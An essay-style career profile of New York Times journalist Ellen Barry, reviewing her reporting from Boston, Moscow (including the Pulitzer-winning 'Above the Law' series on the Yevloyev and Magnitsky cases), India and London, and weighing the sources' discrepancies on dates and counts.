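# Ellen Barry: from foreign correspondent to New York Times mental health reporter

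## Early career and the posts she has held

Ellen Barry (born 1971) is an American journalist who has worked for The New York Times since 2007 and now reports on mental health. She spent eleven years abroad for the paper, in Moscow, Delhi and London. In 2011 she and her colleague Clifford J. Levy won the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, one of the leading awards in American journalism, for "Above the Law", a series on Russia's justice system. Before the Times hired her she had already worked in Moscow once, and had already covered mental health once, for a newspaper in Boston. (The prisoners' rights attorney Ellen M. Barry is a different person.)

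A foreign correspondent is a reporter whom a newspaper posts abroad to cover a country or region. A bureau chief runs the paper's office in a city or region and usually reports from there too. A beat is a subject that an editor assigns a reporter to cover continuously, which in Barry's case is mental health. A Pulitzer finalist is a nominee who makes the jury's shortlist but does not win.

The Pulitzer Prizes' biography of Barry, on the page *The New York Times, by Clifford J. Levy and Ellen Barry*, covers her posts up to 2008. Asia Society (2017), which gave her its Osborn Elliott Prize for reporting on Asia, continues the list through her post in Delhi. Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, reported her latest move, to the Times's health and science desk.

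| Years | Post | Prizes and shortlistings for the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | The Moscow Times, staff reporter | |
| 1996–99 | Boston Phoenix, feature writer | |
| 1999–2003 | The Boston Globe: New England, Central Asia, mental health beat, Iraq desk | Pulitzer finalist, feature writing, 2002; newspaper editors' Distinguished Writing Award, 2002; Pulitzer finalist, beat reporting, 2004; Jesse Laventhol Prize, 2004 (team) |
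| 2004–06 | Los Angeles Times, Atlanta bureau chief; also national correspondent | |
| January 2007–08 | The New York Times, metro desk | Pulitzer finalist, breaking news, 2008 (staff) |
| June 2008–2013 | The New York Times, Moscow correspondent; bureau chief from March 2011 | George Polk Award, 2010; Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, 2011 (both with Levy) |
| June 2013–2017 | The New York Times, Delhi bureau chief | Osborn Elliott Prize, 2017 |
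| 2017–19 | The New York Times, chief international correspondent, London | Pulitzer finalist, feature writing, 2020, for a story she began in Delhi |
| 2019–21 | The New York Times, New England bureau chief, Boston | |
| Announced December 2021 | The New York Times, mental health reporter | |

Published biographies disagree on a few of these dates, mostly because a Pulitzer carries the year of the award, while the work dates from the year before. "Above the Law" ran from May to December 2010 and won the 2011 prize in April of that year, but Nieman Storyboard's *Pulitzer winner Ellen Barry solved a mystery* dates the prize to 2010. Von Twickel's Moscow Times article on the award, *Pulitzer Notes Foreign Media's Impact* (2011), makes the opposite mistake by dating her series on Sudanese refugees to 2002, the year it was shortlisted, although the Globe printed all four parts in 2001.

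The date of her move to Delhi is less certain. Asia Society lists her as bureau chief there from June 2013, while other short biographies list her in Moscow until August. These could both be right if she was appointed in June and left Moscow in August. June is the better date to use because Asia Society was describing the Delhi job itself, while August is only the end date of her Moscow post.

### Moscow and the Boston Phoenix

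Barry graduated from Yale in 1993 with a degree in English and additional coursework in Russian and nonfiction writing, and she used all three at The Moscow Times, an English-language newspaper. Von Twickel quotes the opening of a feature she wrote there in April 1995 about Paul Tatum, an American businessman who died in a contract killing eighteen months later. In it, Tatum comes out of his room for the first time in five days, takes off his loafers and uses a power drill on his own office door.

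Russia was also her first subject at the Boston Phoenix, an alternative weekly that she joined in 1996. "Generation Nyet" covered Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign through the first Russians to reach their late teens after the Soviet Union fell. The Phoenix's *Former Boston Phoenix staff writer Ellen Barry wins Pulitzer Prize* (2011) reprints the article's first scene, a concert in Red Square where an 18-year-old and his friends start chanting Yeltsin's nickname. Barry calls this "the sound of an electorate waking up", though a concert crowd is weak evidence for a claim about the whole electorate. Her choice to cover an election from a concert suggests that she already liked to report from among the people she wrote about. Her later subjects at the paper included Boston's goths, romance novelists, race, and a comatose teenager in Worcester with a reputation for miracles.

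### "The Lost Boys of Sudan"

The Globe hired her in 1999 as a roving reporter in New England. The series that first brought her national attention began as a local story about new arrivals at the Boston airport.

In four long articles, published in January, March, July and December 2001, Barry followed several young Sudanese refugees through their first year in Massachusetts. They were among 3,800 whom the US State Department was resettling in late 2000 from Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The 3,800 were what remained of about 33,000 Dinka and Nuer boys whom civil war had driven from southern Sudan into Ethiopia in the 1980s. In 1991 Ethiopia's own civil war forced them out, and they walked about 300 miles before crossing into Kenya. A former member of parliament who helped look after them estimated that a quarter died on that journey. Some drowned in the Gilo River while fleeing soldiers.

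In the opening part, the boys are still at Kakuma, waiting to hear where they will live. *Strangers in a strange land* (Barry, 2001) introduces John Deng, a 17-year-old from a family of cattle herders, who hopes to go to Chicago because he has seen "Chicago Bulls" shirts and expects to find bulls there. He is sent to Arlington, Massachusetts, instead. Twelve boys land in Boston in December. Indoor heating makes the skin on their arms dry and chalky, and one of them concludes that their skin is shrinking.

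By March they were in high school, and the second article is largely about the gaps their teachers found in their knowledge. One student read a Ray Bradbury story about a house after an atomic blast and took it for fact, so his teacher had to explain why anyone would write down something untrue. A tutor took her students to a costume shop to prove that Barney, the talking television dinosaur, was a person in a suit. The school had first assessed them at an eighth-grade level or below in mathematics, but they picked up new concepts very fast.

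The July article is the strongest of the four because Barry identifies the rule that determined how the young men would live, which was whether they had entered the state before turning 18. About 40 had, and they went to foster families and high school and could attend state universities without paying tuition. About 90 were older. They went to shared apartments and received $428 a month in federal cash for up to eight months, and resettlement agencies pressed them to find work well before the money ran out. One agency told Barry that its average refugee was off assistance in four and a half months, which it considered a success. John Garang, 22, had left Africa six months short of finishing secondary school and had come for an education. Instead he was applying for a sanitation job at the airport, while strangers on the street in Lynn, north of Boston, shouted racist insults at his group.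 Before the flight, officials had given the refugees a graph of their expected happiness that showed a honeymoon, a dip and a recovery, but Garang wrote to the woman who had trained them that his dip had come first.

Barry reported the last part of the series from Mareng, the village in southern Sudan that Deng had left at age five. His mother had let him go because the rebel army promised to teach the children to read, and she expected him back for the school holidays. Fourteen years later she learned that he was alive. She sent word that raiders had left the family ten cows, that one brother had used them to marry, that the other had burned down her hut in revenge, and that she was starving. Deng, meanwhile, had earned an A plus in algebra, but police had arrested him after a fistfight with a roommate. His case was still open when the series ended, and a conviction could have led to his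 deportation.

Some of the series has aged badly. The first two articles depend heavily on the boys' bewilderment, and the narration presents them as centuries removed from America, with phrases such as "pre-modern state". But their bewilderment repeatedly turns into criticism, which keeps the series from being a comedy of ignorance. A refugee preparing for a job interview asks how he can call himself a hard worker when he might turn out not to be one. Another notices that in America the poor are fat and the rich are thin, and asks why. The trip to Mareng also added the parents' views to a story that Americans had mostly told about themselves. The series was a finalist for the 2002 Pulitzer Prize for feature writing, with a citation describing it as an "empathetic and illuminating portrait". The American Society of Newspaper Editors gave it an award for non-deadline writing.

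### The mental health beat

After a short time in Central Asia, Barry took over the Globe's mental health beat. Two of her articles from 2003 are fairly typical of her work on it.

One of her articles concerned the Solomon Carter Fuller Mental Health Center, a state psychiatric facility in Boston. Its opening paragraphs survive in a blog post of the same day, *Psych Drugs of 4 patients switched without OK* (2003). A state agency, the Disabled Persons Protection Commission, had found that a doctor there changed patients' medication in 2002, without their informed consent or a clear medical need, so that they would qualify for a study of a new psychiatric drug. The doctor made the change more than two months before the boards that protect research subjects approved the study. The study was open only to outpatients, so these patients could not properly have entered it. One man who had been stable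 for ten years on the drug Clozaril became acutely psychotic and spent months in and out of hospital wards, with a rare and sometimes lethal reaction to the change of medication. The commission had removed the doctors' names from its report, but officials at the state's mental health department confirmed them.

A second blog, *ah yes...the wonderful world of mental health research* (2003), carries an excerpt from the Globe article in which Barry went beyond the one clinic. She quoted a critic who compared patients in institutions with prisoners, since both may feel pressure to become research subjects. The critic also pointed out that researchers and their employers could profit from recruiting them.

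In the other article the accusation was much weaker, and she handled it differently. In April 2003 a woman shot dead a cardiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital and then killed herself. She had apparently been taking the antidepressant Zoloft. A group affiliated with the Church of Scientology blamed the drug and planned a protest at the hospital. In *Group blames medication*, Barry (2003) cited a psychiatrist at McLean Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, who called the claim "preposterous" and said such drugs were not powerful enough to explain a crime. She added that another McLean researcher had published a study in 1990 in which 3.5 percent of patients on Prozac attempted or committed suicide in a state of severe agitation, and that the same researcher later helped patent a version of the drug meant to reduce such effects. Barry did not write that Zoloft caused the shooting, and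 this evidence doesn't show that it did, but it does show that the worry about side effects had a history within psychiatry too.

Barry was a finalist for the 2004 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for that year describes her subject as "neglected people with mental health problems in Massachusetts", which closely fits the patients at the Fuller center. So when she took the mental health post at the Times some eighteen years later, she was returning to an earlier subject. In *Journalism, Psychiatry, and Public Trust*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, she recalled hearing many of today's criticisms of psychiatry when she was at the Globe: disabling side effects, inexact diagnoses, too much treatment for some people and too little for others. She said such criticism is no longer marginal.

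### Fires, Atlanta and New York

Barry also covered breaking news in these years. She was on the Globe team that reported on the Rhode Island nightclub fire of February 2003, which killed 100 people. The newspaper editors' society awarded the team its 2004 Jesse Laventhol Prize, for news written on deadline. According to her Pulitzer biography, she was briefly on the Globe's Iraq desk in November 2003, the month the Fuller story appeared.

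From 2004 to 2006 she ran the Los Angeles Times bureau in Atlanta, covering the American South. Short biographies tend to mention only this post, but the Pulitzer biography also lists stories she covered well outside the region as a national correspondent: Ned Lamont's campaign for the US Senate in Connecticut, the shooting at an Amish school in Pennsylvania, and attitudes to immigration in the exurbs, the sparsely built areas beyond a city's suburbs. These are the least documented years of her career, and the only ones between the Globe and London without a prize or a shortlisting.

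The New York Times hired Barry in January 2007 for its metro desk, which covers the city and its surroundings. That year she helped cover a Bronx fire that killed nine people, eight of them children, and the coverage was a Pulitzer finalist for breaking news. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for 2008 credits only "Staff", so sources differ on how many times she has been a finalist. Von Twickel counts three before 2011, which is correct if the Bronx fire coverage is included. Asia Society names two, both for work she did alone.

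Barry was a Pulitzer finalist again in 2020, for "The Jungle Prince of Delhi", a story about a family in Delhi that claimed royal descent. She has been a finalist three times under her own name, the figure Nieman Storyboard gives, and four times if coverage of the Bronx fire is included. Talking Biz News places the 2020 recognition in her time as South Asia bureau chief. She began the reporting then, but the text on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for 2020 is dated November 22, 2019, after she had left both Delhi and London.

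She worked on the metro desk for about a year and a half. In June 2008 the Times sent her to Moscow, thirteen years after she had left The Moscow Times.

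## Reporting from Russia and the 2011 Pulitzer Prize

Barry arrived in Moscow in 2008 as a correspondent in a bureau that Clifford Levy had run for almost a year. Russia and Georgia went to war that August, and some of her early reporting was unfavorable to Georgia. In November she and her colleague C. J. Chivers wrote that independent military observers' accounts cast doubt on Georgia's claim to have acted in self-defense. *Ellen Barry*, a list of her articles carried by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, also includes one from September 2009 on a European Union inquiry into the war. An official told her that the investigators would probably conclude that Georgia had started it. Although "Above the Law" is harsh about the Russian state throughout, she did not assume that Moscow's version of events was always false.

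### "Above the Law"

The series argues that powerful people in Russia escaped punishment because the officials who should have pursued them did not. Investigators failed to question witnesses, prosecutors chose mild charges, and judges said they could only consider the evidence before them. In her first article for the series, Barry traces this to the history of the prosecutor's office, which Peter the Great conceived as "the czar's eye" and Stalin turned into an instrument of control. Reforms after the Soviet Union fell had reduced the office's powers, but prosecutors still came under political pressure and rarely investigated people in power.

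The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the nine articles that won, each with a single byline. Three are Barry's.

| Date (2010) | Reporter | Case |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Levy | Beatings of newspaper editors near Moscow, with no arrests |
| June 4 | Barry | The shooting of Magomed Yevloyev in a police car |
| July 4 | Levy | A Siberian mayor whom the security service arrested after she complained about its resort |
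| July 28 | Levy | A policeman who denounced corruption on YouTube and lost his job |
| September 12 | Levy | Police raids on government critics, supposedly to find pirated Microsoft software |
| November 16 | Barry | A Moscow jury that fell apart before it could reach a verdict |
| December 11 | Levy | An opposition candidate's campaign in Novosibirsk |
| December 23 | Barry | The death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky |
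| December 28 | Levy | The trial of a human rights leader who had blamed Chechnya's president for a murder |

In most of Levy's six articles, the authorities retaliate against someone who challenges them. Barry's three are about cases that officials let drop. Such cases are difficult to report because the only trace of a question investigators never asked is a gap in a file, and Barry relied heavily on files.

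Sources differ on how many articles the series had. Longform's *Clifford J. Levey*, which misspells Levy's name, lists the same nine articles as numbered parts. Von Twickel called the work an 11-part series, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tiger of the Week*, a February 2011 notice about Levy, counted 21 articles. Neither explains the figure. Most likely the nine numbered parts are the main stories and the higher counts include accompanying pieces, since the series also had audio and video. The higher counts may also include follow-up news reports.

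### The killing of Magomed Yevloyev

Magomed Yevloyev, 36, founded Ingushetiya.ru, an opposition website in Ingushetia, a republic in the Russian north Caucasus. In August 2008 he flew home from Moscow on the same plane as Murat Zyazikov, the republic's president and the site's chief target. Police escorted Yevloyev off the plane when it landed, and barely half an hour later they left him at a hospital with a bullet wound in the head. The coroner recorded his death at 2:55 p.m. and described the shot as "point blank".

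At 4 p.m. an investigator opened a case of negligent homicide, a charge that Russian prosecutors also use for medical malpractice. He wrote that Yevloyev had tried to wrestle a Kalashnikov from the officer on his right and that a police weapon had then gone off by accident. He had not spoken to any of the three officers in the car and had only read statements supplied by the republic's Interior Ministry. Barry could establish from the times in the record alone that the authorities had settled on an accident before anyone questioned the man who had held the gun, Ibragim Yevloyev (no relation). His first interview began at 4:25.

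Barry then compared the officer's claim that the shooting was an accident with the physical evidence. Thirteen days after the shooting, forensic experts from the prosecutor's office had the officer re-enact it. He said he had never pulled the trigger. By his account, he was pointing a pistol out of the window to his left in case armed supporters attacked the car, and when he turned toward the struggle, his prisoner reared back, hit the pistol and set it off. But the bullet had entered the flat side of the head, an inch above the left ear, which is hard to reconcile with a man throwing his head back. Investigators never presented the results of any check for the dead man's fingerprints on the Kalashnikov.

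The state's transcript of the re-enactment is the strongest evidence in the article, and Barry needed no anonymous source for what happened there. An expert asked whether the gun could have touched the victim's head, and then whether the head had been leaning or bowed. The officer answered that he couldn't explain the details. When the experts handed him a laser pointer to show the path of the shot, he refused, saying it was fundamentally different from a real gun. They used the pointer to demonstrate the shot for him. The investigator asked for questions and got none. One expert then said it was "possible not to rule out this mechanism of injury", and the session ended.

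Yevloyev's father, Yakhya, wanted a murder investigation. Russian law let him hire lawyers to question witnesses. Jambulat Shankhoyev, the police investigator who had authorized the detention, came forward to say that his superiors had asked for the authorization when Yevloyev was already in the police car. "I understood I had been set up," he wrote. When he confronted them, they told him to keep quiet.

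Investigators turned down the lawyers' motions. They would not take testimony from Zyazikov, Shankhoyev, or passengers who might have seen the two men on the plane. They would not subpoena police phone records, and they kept the lawyers out of the re-enactment. They argued, circularly, that they had no legal basis for gathering evidence of a murder because the preliminary inquiry pointed to an accident.

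Barry asked each office who was responsible for this. The regional prosecutor said that he had lost the case to federal investigators after a day and that the judges could have sent it back. The federal investigators told her to ask the judges. The chairman of Ingushetia's Council of Judges said that judges depended on the evidence investigators brought them, and that he would have opened a murder case and downgraded it later if necessary. Each answer is plausible, but together they explain how a killing in police custody could pass through the entire legal system without anyone deciding whether it was murder.

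None of this proves that it was. Zyazikov told a television reporter that he hadn't known Yevloyev was on the plane, and the lawyers only suspected, based on the shared flight and the old feud, that he had initiated the detention. Barry also reports that Yevloyev had left an earlier job as an assistant prosecutor after someone accused him of taking part in a prisoner's murder. The documents support her narrower finding that the state never looked into that possibility in Yevloyev's own case.

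In December 2009 a court convicted the officer of negligent homicide and sentenced him to two years in a prison colony. Yakhya appealed, but the following March the republic's Supreme Court found that prosecutors had overcharged the officer and cut his sentence to two years of house arrest. For comparison, Barry notes that distributing pirated software could bring five years in prison.

Even "house arrest" may be too strong. *Attacks on the Press 2010*, an annual survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes an immediate release with a curfew, limits on travel and a ban on attending mass gatherings. The rest of the outline does not depend on Barry alone, because CPJ's page about the case, *Magomed Yevloyev*, also cites the Russian human rights group Memorial for the conviction and the reduced sentence.

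After the killing, unnamed friends of the dead man declared a blood feud against 13 officials. Yakhya opposed it and told people to leave punishment to the state. Barry reported in June 2010 that the officer was reluctant to go outside for fear of being shot. Two months later, gunmen killed him in Nazran. Yakhya denied that the family was involved, and The Moscow Times' *journalists killer shot dead in nazran* quotes him as saying that the officer "had many enemies". The killing was still unsolved at the end of the year, and revenge had not been established as the motive. The family had also gone to the European Court of Human Rights. Caucasian Knot's *ECtHR accepts complaint of family of "Ingushetia.Ru" owner to consideration* (2009) reports their lawyer as saying that the court had taken up a complaint under the right to life.

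### A jury and a prison inspection

Barry's November article is about juries, which Russia introduced in 1993, taking some decisions away from officials. Juries acquitted defendants in 15 to 20 percent of cases, while judges did so in less than 1 percent. Some of that gap is probably because juries and judges hear different kinds of cases. Only about 600 of the more than one million trials a year had a jury.

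The defendant was Igor Izmestiev, a multimillionaire and former senator whom prosecutors accused of ordering five murders, among other crimes. Iosif Nagle, a juror who directed a small French-language theater, told Barry that two men with security officers' cards had met him after a performance and suggested over vodka that he withdraw by pleading illness. He refused and sent the judge a note about it, which he said went unanswered. A second juror, the retired telephone operator Lidia Vasilyeva, described a similar visit. By late February 2010, only 12 jurors remained, the minimum, and the trial was two or three weeks from deliberations. The judge then suspended it because a victim was ill. The jurors played cards and did crosswords until May. Then one left for Siberia to look after her mother, and the court dismissed the rest.

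Meanwhile, the Constitutional Court had ruled that juries could not hear terrorism cases, because jurors were too easy to intimidate. Prosecutors had added a terrorism charge against Izmestiev in 2008, so three judges would decide his new trial. The accounts of the visits come from the jurors themselves, and a host on state television hinted that the defense had bribed them. But four jurors told the Times that the evidence had not convinced them. Barry does not claim that Izmestiev was innocent, and Vasilyeva thought he was probably guilty of something.

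The December article follows a group of investigators, most of them retired women, into Moscow's Butyrskaya prison, where they tried to find out how Sergei Magnitsky had died. They belonged to the Public Oversight Commission, a new civilian panel led by the veteran activist Valery Borshchev. Magnitsky, 37, worked for a law firm that represented the investment fund Hermitage Capital. The fund had accused police investigators of using companies they had seized from it to collect a $230 million tax refund. The police arrested Magnitsky, and he died on November 16, 2009, after 11 months in pretrial detention. The official cause was sudden heart failure.

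As in her reporting on Yevloyev, Barry reconstructs events from documents and checks officials' accounts against each other. She later used medical records in much the same way. Magnitsky had filed more than 400 complaints. A prison doctor had diagnosed gallstones and pancreatitis and ordered an ultrasound, but the authorities moved him to Butyrskaya, which had few medical facilities, and he never had the scan. The lead investigator in his case refused to intervene.

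The accounts of Magnitsky's last evening contradict each other. A surgeon at the prison hospital where he was finally sent said she had recognized acute pancreatitis, but that at 7 p.m. he began to act erratically and she decided he was psychotic. She called eight guards, who handcuffed him to a bed. Officials said he collapsed while a psychiatrist was examining him, and that doctors tried to revive him before declaring him dead at 9:50. The psychiatrist said the clinic kept him waiting at the gate from about 8 until 9, and that when he got in, Magnitsky had been dead for 15 minutes. If the psychiatrist was right, Magnitsky died about an hour before the official time and could not have collapsed during an examination.

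Barry treats poisoning and septic shock as possible causes of death but accuses nobody of murder, because the evidence conflicts. The coroner found heart disease and no sign of pancreatitis, and a large panel of specialists concluded that the failings in his care had not contributed to his death. But tests three weeks earlier had shown no heart disease, and the same specialists complained that the testimony was too contradictory to establish when or where he died. Hospital staff had taken no blood when he arrived because the laboratory was closed at night.

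Barry shows how the inquiry weakened. President Dmitri Medvedev had demanded an investigation, and for a few weeks prison staff were visibly afraid of Borshchev's panel. A year later, the Interior Ministry had honored the investigators who put Magnitsky in prison and had accused him of the fraud that Hermitage had reported. New members of the oversight panel came from associations of police and secret service veterans.

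### Influence inside Russia

The Pulitzer citation credits the series with "remarkably influencing the discussion inside the country". Von Twickel asked two people in Moscow about this claim the day after the announcement. Borshchev said that the Magnitsky article had "really influenced our situation" and that he hoped the attention would bring results. Tanya Lokshina of Human Rights Watch said that activists and a great many Russian journalists read such articles closely, thanks to websites that translated them. One of these sites, Inosmi, belonged to the state news agency and had translated 19 Times stories that month.

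This is decent evidence of readership among people who already cared. But Borshchev was the central figure in the article he praised, and the 19 translations were of Times stories in general. The Times also had a Russian audience well before the series. The New Republic's *They're Quoting Cindy Mccain In Russia* reported 3,000 comments after the Moscow bureau posted a long article by Levy in Russian, and Global Voices' *Russia* (2008) reported more than 26,000 comments on the bureau's Russian-language blog in its first year. None of these figures measures how much "Above the Law" added to that audience.

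Other prize juries made similar claims. Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners* lists Levy and Barry together for foreign reporting in 2010, and Princeton Alumni Weekly quotes the award announcement, which credited them with having "spurred candid discussion in Russia". The Overseas Press Club gave them its Bob Considine Award jointly and cited a concrete change in how Microsoft did business in Russia.

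That effect is real, but Levy's article produced it. He had reported that lawyers for Microsoft supported the police in software raids on environmentalists and opposition newspapers. The day after publication, the company announced a free license that would automatically cover such groups until 2012, according to *Microsoft Blankets NGOs, Media With Free Licenses* (Bratersky, 2010). E-Commerce Times' *Microsoft Defies Russian Government’s Efforts to Stifle Opposition* adds that Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the article had prompted the change. CPJ had been documenting the raids for some time without that result, so publication in the Times evidently mattered, although the institution that changed was an American company with a reputation to protect.

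Russian officials responded less predictably. After the Times asked repeatedly about the Siberian mayor, a judge released her on bail, and she saw her children for the first time in more than two years. In another of Levy's cases, the paper asked a spokeswoman about an editor whom police had beaten. The next day, investigators questioned the editor for over six hours and, by his account, pressed him to sign a statement that would justify the beating.

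Barry's own cases produced no comparable result. At the end of 2010 the authorities had not acted on the Yevloyev family's request for a new investigation, and in April 2011 Borshchev said it was too early to tell whether anyone would be held accountable for Magnitsky's death. The most tangible penalties came from the US Congress, which later barred Russian officials suspected of ties to the death from entering the United States and ordered the seizure of their assets, according to a Times article excerpted in Russian Untouchables' *Posts Tagged ‘new york times’*. Barry's article can hardly be credited with that law. The citation's claim about discussion is believable, at least for activists and journalists, but the discussion did not solve either case.

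### Bureau chief

Barry succeeded Levy as bureau chief in 2011. Asia Society dates her appointment to March, but she probably took over somewhat later, since von Twickel still described Levy as bureau chief and Barry as a correspondent on April 19, the day after the Pulitzer announcement. Several of her articles as bureau chief are about national politics. Levy had reported from Novosibirsk that the opposition party A Just Russia treated a regional vote in October 2010 as a rehearsal for the parliamentary election a year later. Its candidate there lost badly, after several polling places sent in late results with implausibly high totals for United Russia, the governing party.

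United Russia lost ground in the national election on December 4, 2011. Barry's analysis, which The Tech carried two days later, is about what this meant for Vladimir Putin, then prime minister and preparing to return to the presidency. She says in her first sentence that Putin was not the subject of the vote, but she begins with him watching the early results: "He looked like someone who has just received very bad news." He stumbled through a speech to supporters and barely managed a smile. The scene is a good opening because it directs attention to the person whose authority the party's losses had put in question. It is weaker as evidence of Putin's prospects, and he won back the presidency the next year.

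In May 2012, Barry and Sophia Kishkovsky covered Putin's inauguration, which took place amid protests. A few days earlier, Barry had written about Medvedev, the departing president, whose order to investigate Magnitsky's death had once given Borshchev's panel confidence. She wrote that Medvedev was trying to persuade United Russia's leaders that he was a conservative who could lead the party to victory, but that many of them saw him as Putin's liberal sidekick, who had emboldened the opposition.

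## Reporting from India and London

Barry's best-known articles from Russia each began with a crime and a file of documents. In India, the change she most wanted to explain was slow, involved tens of millions of people and gave a reporter little to witness. She turned to narrative reporting, which tells a factual story about a few people through scenes, based on long observation and records.

### Women and work

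In her first year, Barry noticed how few women she saw when she traveled in North India, and she found statistics to match. In Asia Society's *Everyone Knows That India Is a Hard Place for Women*, a 2017 interview, she said that around 70 million women, largely from rural areas where they had worked on farms, dropped out of the labor force between 2000 and 2012. Only 22 percent of Indian women were still in it, the second-lowest share among the G-20 economies, after Saudi Arabia. Participation fell even though India's economy was growing, women were having fewer children and education levels were rising fast. Economists generally expected growth to bring women into paid work.

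The size of the fall is uncertain. Asia Society's *Asia Abridged Podcast* puts it at more than 20 million women between 2005 and 2012. If both figures are simple headcounts, they can both be right only if nearly 50 million women left in the first five years. More likely, the larger figure also counts women who would have been working if the participation rate had held steady as the population grew.

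Barry came to believe that economics held rural women back more than religious dogma did, and that market forces could change their position. She told Firstpost, in *New York Times' Ellen Barry's India stint is ending*, that if more women earned money for their families, girls would be treated better, get more schooling, and marry later. She also wanted to shift attention away from rape and honor killing, which attract readers' attention much more easily.

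The first story, published at the end of January 2016, is set in Peepli Khera, a small village in Uttar Pradesh, among former beggars who were some of the poorest people Barry met in India. Women there had found jobs at meat-packing plants. According to Longform's *Indian Women Seeking Jobs Confront Taboos and Threats* (2016), they walked 10 miles to work, and their pay supported hungry children and drunk husbands. When the village ordered them to stop, a few refused and went to the law.

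One of them, Geeta, was already an outcast when Barry met her. She walked into a circle of women Barry was interviewing, looked each of them over and announced, "None of these women is my friend." Her friend Premwati was not a rebel and had more to lose, which she did lose over several months. Barry made Premwati the moral center of the story because she carried on despite being afraid. This was a good choice because Geeta's story alone might have led readers to think that women needed only courage.

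Barry attributes the hostility mostly to the interests of people who benefit when women stay at home. Caste leaders want to preserve arranged marriage, mothers-in-law want their sons' wives as free labor, and moneylenders want to protect their profits. A woman's wage also changes what her children eat. Small children in Peepli Khera often showed signs of protein malnutrition from a diet of flatbread and salt, but when their mothers had jobs they got lentils and vegetables twice a day.

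The second story, from September 2016, follows young women who had left their villages to work in garment factories in Bangalore. Patheos' *Newfound Independence, from Lowell Mills to the Bangalore Garment Factories* (2016) describes the government program that led to their move by encouraging manufacturers to recruit in rural areas. Barry had four or five months, so she followed eight or ten new arrivals closely and waited for something to happen to one of them. Two sisters, Shashi and Prabhati, became the main characters after Prabhati had to go home. Prabhati had wanted to escape village life perhaps more than anyone else in the hostel.

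Barry explained in Asia Society's *Award-Winning Journalist Ellen Barry on India's Missing Women Workers* that poor families often let their daughters migrate but had them leave work within months to marry. Many families concluded that sending a daughter to a factory was too great a financial risk.

Barry's reporting on two pairs of women can't account for the national figure of 70 million, which mainly reflects women who stopped working on farms. Her subjects were fighting to keep other jobs or had just started them. Her reporting is good evidence of what can stop a woman from working even when a job exists, but not of how often that happens or how many women lost farm work and found nothing nearby to replace it.

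Barry's main condition in choosing subjects was that the women be comfortable with her writing about them in a newspaper that people in India could read. She gave up a third story after many weeks because nobody would let her use a real name. Women who agree to be named are probably bolder than most or, like Geeta, have less standing left to lose. Even Shashi turned down an offer to translate the article into Oriya, her family's language, because she thought it would put her in danger.

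The recruitment was not unusual. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, interviewed women in a Bengaluru (Bangalore) hostel who had come from poor villages in much the same way. One woman's father, afraid to send her so far, agreed to a six-month trial, and she was still there four years later. Her case ended very differently from Prabhati's, and a survey would be needed to find out which outcome is more common.

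Barry was open about how her presence affected what she saw. The first 20 times she walked into Peepli Khera, everyone stopped what they were doing to watch her. Neighbors avoided violence while she was there, then whispered to her in the morning about what had happened overnight. The village chief once physically pushed her out, and she suspected that people were about to beat someone. She therefore depended on other people's accounts of some of the most important events in the village, however long she stayed.

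Asia Society gave the work its $10,000 Osborn Elliott Prize in May 2017. Jury chair Marcus Brauchli praised "subtle, beautifully descriptive narratives" about the conflict between old traditions and a modernizing economy. One of the six jurors, Somini Sengupta, also worked for the Times. The two finalists had covered more obviously dramatic subjects: North Korea's rulers and the killings in the Philippines' drug war.

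The prize also covered an article about air pollution rather than women's work, "Two Children, One Rich, One Poor, Gasping for Air in Delhi's Smog" (November 2016). Barry again illustrated a large problem through two people, this time choosing them for the difference in their families' wealth.

Barry could also work quickly. In 2016 Indian security forces fired pellet guns at protesters in Kashmir, and she opened her article on the resulting eye injuries with an operation to repair one damaged eye. Geeta Anand, a colleague and friend, told Firstpost that Barry had produced the article in two or three days. The operation already had a patient, a danger and an outcome, which gave her much of the narrative.

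### A murder in Peepli Khera

Barry's last story from India, published in August 2017, was about a killing in Peepli Khera. In *Ellen Barry and "How to Get Away with Murder in Small-Town India"*, her annotation of the story for Nieman Storyboard, she explains that she had gone back there hoping to write good news about subsidized gas stoves. Instead she heard that a man named Mukesh had beaten his wife, Geeta, to death the year before in front of at least a dozen people, and that the police had released him within hours. She was not the same Geeta as the woman in the 2016 story.

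In Russia Barry had relied on official files, but in Peepli Khera people told her what had happened. Mukesh described the killing in detail when she and her colleague Suhasini Raj asked. A constable kept saying that the victim had fallen down the stairs, but after accepting a ride home in the reporters' van, he told them it was murder. The village chief, Jahiruddin Mewati, said on the record that he had arranged the cover-up because Mukesh's extended family controlled 150 votes and he had won his last election by 91.

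Jahiruddin's pursuit of votes helped women earn money but also let a man go free after killing his wife, which complicates the earlier story. He had bribed caste leaders to let the community's women work as day laborers, and Barry saw the results in new brick houses and better-fed children.

Barry wrote the article in the first person at her editor's suggestion and made herself a slightly ridiculous character, a rich foreigner whose name the chief had never learned. She would later take a similar approach in writing about Delhi's supposed royal family. The constable told her that people would read her article and decide that India would progress "only after 100 years". She had some sympathy with him, and wrote that foreign correspondence has "a whiff of colonialism".

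After publication, the police arrested Mukesh. Barry was gratified but uneasy, because he was his children's only caretaker and the police were not investigating the corruption in their own ranks.

### London and "The Jungle Prince of Delhi"

Barry moved to London that summer as chief international correspondent. She could write about any region, but she told Firstpost that she planned to concentrate on Europe and the rise of right-wing populism and nationalism, which she had already observed in Russia. In July 2018, she and Martin Selsoe Sorensen wrote "In Denmark, Harsh New Laws for Immigrant 'Ghettos'", about special rules that Denmark was introducing for poor, heavily Muslim neighborhoods. One would require children to spend at least 25 hours a week in instruction away from home from the age of one. The article opens with a pregnant woman whose baby would be subject to the rules.

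Her most ambitious story of this period had begun in Delhi. Oudh, or Awadh, was a kingdom in northern India that the British annexed in 1856, deposing its last king, Wajid Ali Shah. In the 1970s a woman who called herself Begum Wilayat Mahal moved into New Delhi's railway station with her children, servants and dogs. She claimed descent from the king and one of his wives, Hazrat Mahal, who had helped lead the revolt of 1857, and she demanded the family's palaces back. After about ten years the government gave her Malcha Mahal, a ruined fourteenth-century hunting lodge in a Delhi forest.

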